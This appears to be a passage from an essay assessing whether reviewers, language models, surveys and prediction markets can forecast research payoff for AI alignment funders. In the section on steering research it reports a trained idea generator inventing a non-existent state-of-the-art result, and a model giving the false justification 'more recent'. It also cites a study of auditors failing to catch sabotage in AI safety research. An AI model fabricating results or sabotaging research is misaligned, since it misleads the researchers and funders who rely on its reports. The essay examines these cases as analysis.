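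Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 of these grants, awarded from 1980 to 2008. Their 2015 paper, reprinted with notes as Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, found that grants with a score one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer publications and received 15% fewer citations. The drop was 19% for high-impact publications and 14% for patents building on the research. The figures are adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, institutions and career stages, so reviewers were doing more than favouring well-known applicants. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren took this as a sign that grant reviewers "do on average have a clue".

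Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, an interview with Agha, mentions the common criticism that panels can weed out weak proposals but can't identify groundbreaking ones. Li and Agha's averages don't rule this out, because they cover the whole range of funded grants, including some that scored worse than the 40th percentile. By 2015 the agency seldom funded anything worse than the 20th percentile.

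*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) therefore reanalysed the same data using only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations about 54% of the time. Grants with scores of 2 or better received more citations on average than the rest, but between 3 and 20 the score made no clear difference. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

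These findings are less contradictory than they look. Fang and colleagues also found that each extra percentile point was associated with about 9.6 fewer citations. Two grants ten points apart would differ by 96 citations on average, a large gap compared with the median of 128 citations per grant. But individual grants' citation counts typically differed from the prediction by around 600. Even with 100 grants from each level, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 86 citations between the two averages. A signal this weak can be of some use to an agency with 100,000 grants but would be hard for a funder with 60 to detect.

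Range restriction presumably explains much of the drop in predictive power among the best grants, as it may for accepted papers, and nobody knows what the rejected applications would have produced. Two other problems make it hard to know how good the reviewers were. Newer grants tended to have better scores, because competition had increased, and more citations, because reference lists had grown. This would make scores look more predictive than they were. The agency also sometimes funds applications with poor scores, which made up 13% of grants of this type from 2003 to 2007. If its staff had good reasons for choosing them, these grants would do better than their scores suggested, making the reviewers look worse than they were.

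Good peer review could mean giving the best scores to the best projects, or to the best projects that nobody else would fund, according to slides that COSSA (2015), an American association of social science organisations, published about Li and Agha's study. The second matters more to a funder who wants to make a difference, but neither study of NIH grants measured it.

A smaller comparison suggests that reviewers agree more on which proposals deserve serious consideration than on which should win. In *Applicants as reviewers*, a funder assessed the same proposals with a conventional panel and by having applicants review each other's work. The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose 11, with only three in common. Yet nine of the applicants' ten had made the panel's shortlist, and the panel had discussed eight of them at its meeting.

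### Highly cited papers that journals rejected

Journals make a similar choice when they decide what to publish. Their rejected papers are easier to track than rejected grant applications because many are later published elsewhere. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of such papers in 2015. It covered 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004, according to PNAS's *In This Issue* (2015).

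The three journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the 62 were cited more on average than the 757. Papers that the journals rejected after peer review also had more citations than those that editors rejected without review. Yet the three journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

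The result is less damning than it sounds, because the journals had accepted only 62 (7.6%) of the 819 published papers. If they had chosen those 62 at random, the chance of including none of the top 14 would still have been about one in three. The study therefore doesn't show that the journals were worse than chance at spotting the most important papers. It does suggest that they weren't much better, because if each accepted paper had been three times as likely as a rejected one to reach the top 14, the chance of accepting none of them would have been below 5%.

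Editors may also have rejected some of these papers because they suited specialist journals better, which isn't a mistake about quality, and authors may have improved their papers after rejection. But publication in *The Lancet* itself brings a paper readers and probably citations, so the higher average for accepted papers exaggerates the editors' skill.

Comparing papers within the same journal can reduce that last problem. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* followed rejected manuscripts to the journals that eventually published them, where they received on average only about 40% as many citations as the median paper. Since the other papers benefited from the same journal's prestige, this is better evidence that the editors and reviewers who rejected the manuscripts had noticed real weaknesses, or at least a lack of interest to other researchers.

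### Filtering weak work and ranking strong work

Experts can filter out much of the work that will have little impact. No one has shown that they can rank the strong work that remains, at least in the way conferences, funding agencies and journals usually ask them to. A funder could reasonably use expert reviewers to cut 800 applications to 100, but should expect the order of those 100 to depend heavily on who the reviewers were.

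Nearly all of these studies measure success by citations, but how well citations reflect value is itself in question. Suppose experts' ratings correlate with the true value of research at 0.5, citations correlate with it at 0.4, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The ratings would then correlate with citations at only 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, even though they were the better measure of value. The weak correlations could therefore mean that experts are poor judges, that citations are a poor measure, or both. Li and Agha's patent results are a partial exception, and they agree with the citation results. But disagreement between committees is a problem however success is measured, because two panels that choose different papers can't both have chosen the best ones.

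These studies also measure the judgement of ordinary reviewers, not of people with a reputation for exceptional taste. Hamming or Olah might do much better, but a funder would need a way to identify such people other than by their past success, which could be partly luck. The funder in the example also faces a harder comparison than most reviewers do. Few people know both interpretability and the mathematics of rare failures well, and those who know one usually chose it because they think it is promising.

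A test of whether alignment researchers can rank strong ideas would need to collect their predictions before the results are known and score them against something other than citations, such as which of two methods did better in an experiment. Researchers have begun running such tests in machine learning, partly to compare experts with language models.

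## Language models trained to predict research impact

A language model can make thousands of forecasts in the time an expert needs for a few dozen, so its accuracy is much easier to measure. Researchers have given these models three tasks: predicting which paper will collect more citations, which idea will work better in an experiment, and what a research community will study next. A model can be good at one task and poor at the others, and none of the three directly tests whether it can predict which research will make AI safer.

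### Which paper will collect more citations

*MIRAI* (2026) mentions an earlier system that predicted citations from a paper's text. The system's forecasts for computational linguistics papers had a rank correlation of 0.436 with the actual citation counts.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of preprints from 2024 or earlier. The papers in each pair came from the same subcategory and had similar dates. Given both titles and abstracts, the model wrote out some reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. It did this eight times for each pair. A correct prediction received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the eight. Citation counts determined the correct answers, so nobody had to label the pairs by hand.

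Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the right paper both times, because language models often favour whichever option comes first. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. The best trained model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training for this task, scored 81.6%. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. On computer science papers, the closest to alignment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the trained model scored 83.5%. Two other general-purpose models also beat the trained one on these papers.

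These percentages are higher than they would be on random pairs of papers, because in every test pair one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. If a forecast correlates with citations at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, it would pick the right paper in about 67% of random pairs, but in about 80% of pairs whose citation gap is more than one standard deviation. So the 82.7% doesn't mean that the model beats a two-year citation count, which by the earlier conversion picks the right paper in about 75% of random pairs.

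A second test used 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 83.1%. It did almost as well (81.4%) on the 194 pairs from September to December, which were published after its base model was released, so it can't have learned from its training data how famous those papers became. But Tong and colleagues took the citation counts for this test in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. The model therefore predicted early citations, the same signal a funder could get by waiting.

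A forecast made on the day of publication saves the funder from waiting for early citations. But it can't be a better guide to safety than those citations unless the model has also learned something about safety that citation counts don't reflect. With the made-up correlations used earlier, early citations correlated with safety at about 0.11. A forecast that correlated with early citations at 0.7 would then correlate with safety at about 0.08.

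It is hard to tell what the model has learned. Training improved its accuracy even on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, so it isn't simply recognising famous authors. Training also helped on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. But the model also picked the paper with more online attention, measured by Altmetric scores, in 86.3% of 599 pairs. Tong and colleagues present this as a sign that its judgement carries over to other measures. One would also expect this result if the model had learned what gets noticed, since publicity raises Altmetric scores much more easily than it raises citations.

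They call the ability they train "scientific taste". The term fits poorly, at least for the citation test, because the abstracts describe finished papers and usually include the results. Research taste, as Olah and Nanda use the term, is needed before there are any results.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used a language model to extract a research goal and a description of the idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and tried to leave out the findings. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more, and trained a model to predict the class from this text. It put 48.0% of the test papers in the right class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was no more than one class out for 90.6% of papers, but always answering "medium" would achieve 62%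 by that measure.

The five classes were nearly equal in size, but in research as a whole very few papers get 40 citations a year. Suppose a model correctly flags 60% of the papers in the top class and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the test set, where 17% of papers were in the top class, about 71% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of papers were in the top class, about 11% of its flags would be right.

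Kale and colleagues also corrected the citation counts for a paper's age but not for its subject, so a model could do fairly well by predicting more citations for deep learning than for database theory. Each paper in their data supplies one goal and one idea, so their model could also rely on the popularity of the goal. They criticise Tong and colleagues for a similar weakness, since comparing papers with different goals lets a model rely on the popularity of a topic.

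### Which idea will work better

Language models can also be trained to predict experimental results, which, unlike citation counts, don't depend on how well known the work is. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas that the same conference paper had compared, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea won on more of the paper's benchmarks, and connected it to a search system that could look up earlier papers. On 1,585 newer, hand-checked pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without the training.

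Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the harder pairs. Each researcher judged only the pairs in their own topic.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Best expert in each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |

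The experts' majority vote was no better than random guessing. The system judged only seven more pairs correctly, and the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the gap. The figure for the best experts is probably too high, because Wen and colleagues identified them by their scores on the same 45 pairs.

The experts didn't agree much with one another either. An expert's answer matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own answer counts towards that majority, so even five people answering by coin toss would match their majority 69% of the time.

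This result suggests that a funder shouldn't give much weight to a quick opinion about which of two similar methods will win, even from someone who has published on the subject. It doesn't show that experienced researchers have no taste, because they spent about nine minutes on each pair and the pairs were difficult. A researcher choosing a project would normally think for longer and try a small experiment first.

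Published comparisons are also a flawed test because authors rarely publish a method that loses to the old one, so a model could score well by working out which idea was new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea didn't lead the system to favor it either. They then tried 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which hadn't been selected for publication, and the system got 21 right (63.6%). This is the fairest of the tests, but with so few pairs the confidence interval runs from 47% to 78%.

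*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas, built from 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. A small trained model reached 77.1% accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Its accuracy was about 71% when the two ideas had performed similarly and about 85% when the gap was large.

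Their main test, though, used ideas from the same years and mostly the same leaderboards as the training set, so it was not really a forecast. On newer results from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model's accuracy fell to 45.7%. Other versions reached up to 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. All of these beat the 25% expected from guessing under the two-order rule, but most of the advantage from training was gone. Their best model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, well below the 77% scored by the system that Wen and colleagues had trained.

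Such models can also give poor reasons for their choices. One version learned to justify a choice by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

Newer general-purpose models can make useful predictions about research without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs on the programs' scores. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real effects (R² = 0.49). Under a simple bell-curve model, running only Claude's top choice would achieve about 70% of the gain from running every change and keeping the best.

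The 82% may overstate how well the models would do on ordinary research ideas. Bansal and colleagues had asked the models that wrote the ideas to make half of them harmful to the score, so that there would be failures to predict. The changes were plausible, but a deliberately bad idea is presumably easier to spot than one that was meant to work but fails. All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. A funder looking for rare big successes would prefer accurate predictions or overestimates.

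Access to past results helps more than a better model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered records of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models. Letting a language model read earlier records from the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting they tested 13 models, and the weakest model with records predicted better than the strongest without them. This fits Nanda's view that people mostly learn taste from feedback. It also means the forecasts are best where many similar experiments already exist, which isn't the case for a new research direction.

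### Why benchmark success is still not payoff

A benchmark result is closer to payoff than a citation count is, because a method that beats its rivals on a well-chosen test has achieved something even if nobody noticed. Use of a method is the most direct form of payoff. Forecasts of benchmark results can also be checked within weeks, so a forecaster can't excuse a wrong one by saying it will be proved right later.

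Papers on sparse autoencoders and on defences against adversarial examples reported many benchmark gains that turned out to matter little. A model that had correctly predicted each of those gains would have recommended more work of the same kind.

Another gap is that benchmark scores don't reflect how a method is used. In Wen and colleagues' example of two jailbreaking methods, the winner is the one that breaks more models, whether it helps a company find weaknesses before release or helps an attacker.

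A more basic problem for the funder choosing between two directions is that these systems compare ideas with the same goal and the same test. A technique for reading a network's internal representations and a theory of rare failures have no benchmark in common, so there is nothing for the model to predict. The model could help the funder with the smaller decision of choosing between two interpretability projects.

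### What researchers will study next

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called IdeaForecastBench. A model reads a topic's recent papers up to a cutoff date and proposes five research ideas. Another model then compares each idea with the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months and decides whether any of them carries it out. The test has 624 rounds, one for each combination of 52 machine-learning topics and 12 monthly cutoffs.

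An open model in the Qwen2.5 family scored highest, using a short summary of recent papers. At least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of rounds, and 55% of its ideas matched overall. GPT-4.1 scored 76% and 30% with the same method.

Vagueness probably explains part of that difference, since a broad idea, such as a better way to train language models, is easier to match to a later paper. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was, without showing it any later papers, and it rated the Qwen2.5 ideas as much broader. The most specific ideas matched a paper about 21% of the time and the most general about 41%. The scores also depend on how strictly the judging model defines a match. For a newer Qwen model, requiring a close match on the details cut the share of successful rounds from 53% to 5%.

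It's also unclear how many of the matches are real. When people checked matches from an earlier version of the benchmark, they confirmed only about 46% of those that a judging model had accepted, though they often disagreed with one another. The papers date from 2024 and 2025, so some of the models may also have seen them during training.

Even if all of this were fixed and a model could predict precisely what a field would do next, that wouldn't show that the work was worth doing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In 2019, a good forecaster would have correctly predicted many more papers on adversarial examples, and in late 2023, a wave of new sparse autoencoders. A funder who followed those forecasts would have backed directions that disappointed their supporters.

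A forecast of this kind may be more useful to a funder as a guide to what would happen without a grant. If a model confidently predicts that several groups will soon pursue an idea, the idea probably doesn't need the money. An idea that is promising on other grounds but appears in no forecast is a better candidate. Nobody has tested whether the forecasts are good enough for this use. The model would have to reliably predict what researchers will *not* do, which IdeaForecastBench doesn't measure.

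### How little of this concerns alignment

None of these studies reports how well a model predicts the citations or results of alignment papers specifically. Wen and colleagues included "alignment" among the five topics they gave their experts, but they don't report separate scores for each topic. Those scores would have meant little with only 6 to 12 pairs per topic, because it takes about 85 pairs to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right 65% of the time from one who is guessing. IdeaForecastBench includes both language-model safety and alignment training among its 52 topics, but it doesn't report separate scores either.

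The closest thing to a direct test covers only six AI safety experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers and ten AI models often failed to predict the results, even though the researchers included the people running the experiments.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to plan the best first experiment for an alignment proposal. Another language model graded the plans and was instructed to draw on its "research taste". The grades therefore reflect one model's assessment of another's plans. High grades would be evidence of research taste if someone ran the experiments and the highly graded plans proved more informative.

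Alignment could be harder to predict than the rest of machine learning, because there are fewer past results to train on and many of its goals have no agreed benchmark. But much alignment research now consists of ordinary experiments on language models, the kind of work these models were trained on. Testing whether they predict alignment results less accurately would be inexpensive.

### Steering research by predicted citations

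Tong et al. and Kale et al. both used their citation predictors to train a second model that proposes research ideas, so a wrong forecast can affect those ideas as well as mislead the person who reads it.

In Tong and colleagues' version, the second model reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas. The citation predictor compares each idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training, three other language models chose the new ideas over those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. However, these judges were asked which idea would get more citations, so they applied the same standard as the reward. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a predictor that had never learned from citation data, the new ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from training against a judge of some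 kind, whether or not it had learned from citations.

Kale and colleagues trained their idea generator in a similar way, and the share of ideas that language models judged impactful rose from 31% to 52%. GPT-4.1 judged 82% of the trained generator's ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 20%, although both preferred them to the untrained generator's. Nobody has carried out the ideas from either study.

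In one example from Kale and colleagues, the trained generator invented a result. When prompted for an idea about detecting fake faces held up to a camera, it generated a description of a new system that achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, but no such system existed. The judges liked the idea for being concrete and technical, and the invented result probably contributed to that impression.

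People can exploit the same weakness. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out that a model reading only an abstract can detect a claim of originality but can't check it. The paper cites an experiment on 20 *Nature Communications* papers in which rewriting the abstracts raised the ratings from AI reviewers. If funders scored applications with a citation predictor, applicants would soon learn which phrases raise their scores, and using those phrases would be cheaper than buying citations.

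Even if nobody cheated, a model rewarded for predicted citations would favour topics that are already popular. Matching pairs by subcategory doesn't prevent this, because one machine learning subcategory can contain both a fashionable kind of interpretability and an obscure branch of learning theory. Early citation counts are also biased against highly novel papers, so a predictor trained on young papers would learn to score such papers too low, and the model would inherit that bias.

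The forecasts could then become self-fulfilling. Suppose two directions each produced 100 papers last year, and every new paper cites ten of last year's papers from its own direction. If each direction produces 150 papers this year, last year's papers will receive 15 citations each on average. Now suppose a model scores the first direction slightly higher, and funders who trust it shift enough funding to move 50 of this year's papers from the second direction to the first. The first direction then produces 200 papers and the second 100, so last year's papers average 20 citations in the first direction and 10 in the second. The next version of the model, trained on these counts, will score the first direction twice as high, even though last year's papers haven't changed.

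Human reviewers are influenced by fashion too, and a model might be less influenced by it than some of them are. But reviewers disagree with one another, which gives an unusual proposal more chances to find support. If any given funder has a 20% chance of liking the proposal and ten funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one will support it is 89%. If all ten rely on the same model, the chance is 20%.

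Both groups recognise some of these dangers. Tong and colleagues write that such systems should assist rather than replace human judgement, and that citations can miss papers whose influence comes late. Kale and colleagues warn that citations may reflect popularity, institutional advantage and the dominant way of thinking in a field. They suggest that future work could reward other outcomes, such as whether a result can be reproduced or people adopt the software. That would be an improvement for alignment, but someone would first have to collect data on those outcomes for enough projects to train on.

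## What funders could use instead of early citations

Even a weak signal can be worth using if it takes almost no effort to collect. Early citations correlate with long-term citations at 0.72. If long-term citations correlate with payoff at 0.4, and early citations carry no other information about payoff, then early citations would correlate with payoff at 0.72 × 0.4, or about 0.29. Of two random directions, the one with more early citations would then be the better one about 59% of the time.

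If early citations and payoff both follow a bell curve, the best tenth of directions have an average payoff 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The tenth with the most early citations have an average payoff only about 0.5 standard deviations above it (0.29 × 1.75).

Research payoffs are probably much more unequal than a bell curve would imply. If the logarithm of payoff follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and correlates with early citations at 0.29, the best 1% of directions would produce about 37% of the value. The most cited tenth would produce about 24%, 2.4 times as much as a random tenth, while the best tenth would produce 76%. A funder who backed only the most cited tenth would still miss about 70% of the very best directions. The real result could be worse, because early citations are less informative about the most successful papers than about typical ones.

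Funders can improve on early citations by finding signals more closely tied to payoff, or by funding research in ways that depend less on forecasts.

### Use, replication and simple baselines

A funder can find out whether anyone uses a method by reading companies' system cards and asking their safety teams what they run. This takes a few days per research direction. Adoption by a company that didn't help develop the method is better evidence than adoption by the inventors' employer.

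But adoption comes late. Human feedback took about five years to go from its first paper to a widely used product. Companies also keep some safety methods private, and may adopt a method because it makes a product more attractive. Adoption is therefore more useful for judging older directions than for choosing new ones.

Independent replication can come sooner. A funder pays a second team to repeat the main experiment, preferably with a different model. In the replication projects described earlier, half of the 80 papers failed to replicate, and citation counts did not predict which ones. Many alignment experiments need only computing time and a few weeks of work, so a funder could set aside a small part of each grant for replication. However, replication shows only that a result is real. Several teams could confirm that sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity accurately without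 learning whether that helps anyone.

Comparing a method with the simplest available alternative comes closer to measuring its usefulness. Comparisons with linear probes showed the limits of sparse autoencoders with little effort. A simple baseline can also expose a flawed benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. It would score well because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the benchmark's main score gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless one.

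Comparisons with simple baselines can also mislead, because a new method may lose to a mature one for years before overtaking it, as neural networks did. A funder should be slower to give up on a direction that loses such a comparison if its supporters said beforehand what would have to change for it to win.

### Whether a safety score only tracks capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Companies will raise those scores anyway by building better models, so a grant that raises them may add little.

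In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of how closely safety scores track general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They treated this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's general capability. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

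| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
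| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are at least as closely tied to general capability as capability benchmarks are to one another on average. On the two benchmarks with negative figures, more capable models behaved worse.

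Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark with random scores would pass their test. They count correlations below 0.4 as low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Estimates from smaller samples are even less reliable. Wang, Han and their co-authors at first saw a trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

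A benchmark that fails the test can still be useful for judging a project. The Brier score, a measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.955 across language models because it also rewards correct answers. It can still show whether a technique improves a particular model's confidence estimates. A funder assessing a technique should therefore compare the same model with and without it, and check that the safety score rose by more than any gain in capability would explain.

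Passing the test on one benchmark is weak evidence of safety in general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often ranked models quite differently from others with the same label. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), however, reports that models that do well on one alignment behaviour, such as honesty, tend to do well on others, such as resistance to manipulation. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, a funder should look for improvement on several measures. Running a few benchmarks on two dozen models costs little compared with a research grant.

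### Surveys of experts

Individual reviewers are poor at ranking strong work, but a structured survey can combine many opinions on the questions a funder cares about. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked researchers to rate the areas they knew on two five-point scales. The first was importance, or whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The second was tractability, or whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

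Asking how valuable success in a research area would be, and separately how much more money would help, is better than asking whether the research is good. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" ranked 13th, and traditional machine-learning theory was near the bottom.

But the ranking is too imprecise to use for allocating money. Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and the average area received about five assessments. Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to score. The top area, on predicting new capabilities as models grow, scored 21.25 based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of those importance ratings had been 3 instead of 5, the area would have scored about 18.4 and dropped to sixth place.

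The survey may also favour already visible work, since O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key publications in each area. Those people then rated their own specialities, and 52 of the 53 found at least one direction they considered both important and tractable. The responses were anonymous, so nobody could check how much the ratings reflected loyalty to their own subject. A slow theoretical direction would also score badly on progress within two years, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

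A funder could fix some of this by paying 20 or 30 people to rate the same short list, including areas outside their own. At $150 an hour, four hours each from 25 people would cost $15,000. The Delphi method adds rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study that assessed AI risks, not research directions. The extra rounds can correct misunderstandings, but they can also bring back the social influence that made the song markets less predictable.

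Nobody yet knows whether highly rated areas later produce more. The IAPS ratings date from early 2025, so someone could start checking them soon.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30%. Someone who has better information can profit by trading, which moves the price towards a more accurate probability.

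The best evidence on forecasting research outcomes comes from prediction markets on replications. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The markets predicted 73% of the results correctly, and their prices correlated with the results at 0.58. This is twice the correlation of 0.29 assumed between citations and payoff, though replication is easier to predict. The average answer in a simple survey of the same kind of experts correlated at 0.56, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking many informed people, with or without a market.

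LessWrong has prediction markets on posts about alignment and other subjects, which it describes as an experiment. When a post reaches 100 karma, a program opens a market on whether it will be among the roughly 50 winners of the annual review, starting at the 14% base rate. Many of these markets have had no traders, so their price is still 14%. They use play money, and a trader who is certain a post will lose must tie up 86 units to gain 14. At one point, the markets had obvious errors, such as a 14% chance of winning for an obituary notice.

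Markets were no better than votes at picking the winners of an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Of the ten essays that traders favoured most, seven won a prize or an honourable mention, compared with nine of the ten with the most karma on the EA Forum. Nobody placed a significant bet on two of the four main winners. One contest is weak evidence, and the traders could see the karma.

A funder could subsidise a prediction market to attract traders, but the market would still need a question with a clear answer, and "Will this direction make AI safer?" doesn't have one. If a panel or a vote decides the result, traders will try to predict the panel or the voters. Few people also want to lock up money for five years. Markets work better for short-term questions, such as whether a method will beat a linear probe on a hidden test within six months.

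### Funding designs that need less forecasting

A funder can make small grants first and commit most of its money after seeing the results. Suppose it has $10 million and wants to back two of 20 candidate directions. It could give two directions $5 million each now, or spend $100,000 testing each of the 20 and then give the best two $4 million each. If the test results correlate with payoff at 0.6 instead of 0.29, testing roughly doubles the gain from selection and uses 20% of the money that would have gone to the main projects.

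Using a six-month grant to decide who gets a larger one works only if the test at the end is informative. Such a short grant favours directions that produce quick results, as early citation counts do. Researchers may also choose an easy demonstration to secure the larger grant. A theoretical group might need a different milestone, such as a proof for a simplified case, and some good directions will have no useful milestone within six months.

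A funder can also spread its money across several directions. If each of ten directions has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Spreading doesn't raise the expected number of successes per dollar unless the first dollars in a direction do more than later ones. Early dollars plausibly do more where nobody else is funding the work, but grants that are too small may support ten projects that can't finish. The directions may also fail together. For example, ten methods that assume researchers can read a model's reasoning would become less useful if future models stopped writing it down.

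In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The rationale is that reviewers can filter applications better than they can rank them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for one of its grant schemes since 2013. The Alignment Project could have drawn its 60 grants from its 101 shortlisted applications. If the correlation between its final ranking and payoff is 0.1, a lottery would have lowered the average payoff by less than 0.07 standard deviations.

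In return, the funder would learn what difference its grants make. The 41 losers would resemble the 60 winners except for the money, so any systematic difference later would be due to the grant. With so few projects, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, but the funder could combine several rounds to detect smaller ones. A lottery's main weakness is that it ignores what the reviewers know about the applications. If one application is clearly outstanding, the funder should fund it without a draw.

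Funders could also support people for a long time and let them choose their work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its biologists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment, which suggests that they took more risks.

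The institute had picked these scientists for their promise, so their success may partly reflect good selection, which no statistical adjustment can fully rule out. The study also measured success mainly by citations. The model has drawbacks for alignment because many researchers are too new to have a track record, and a funder who expects human-level AI within a decade would be committing money for much of the time left before it arrives.

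Finally, a funder can pay after the results are in, which removes most of the need to forecast. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease. They could describe in advance what a successful vaccine had to do. An alignment funder can rarely do that, so a panel would have to decide what an achievement was worth, perhaps years later. Researchers also need salaries in the meantime. Payment after results therefore works best as an addition to ordinary grants. For instance, a funder could offer a prize for a sound demonstration that a popular method fails, since people have little other reason to do that work.

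### What alignment funders have been doing

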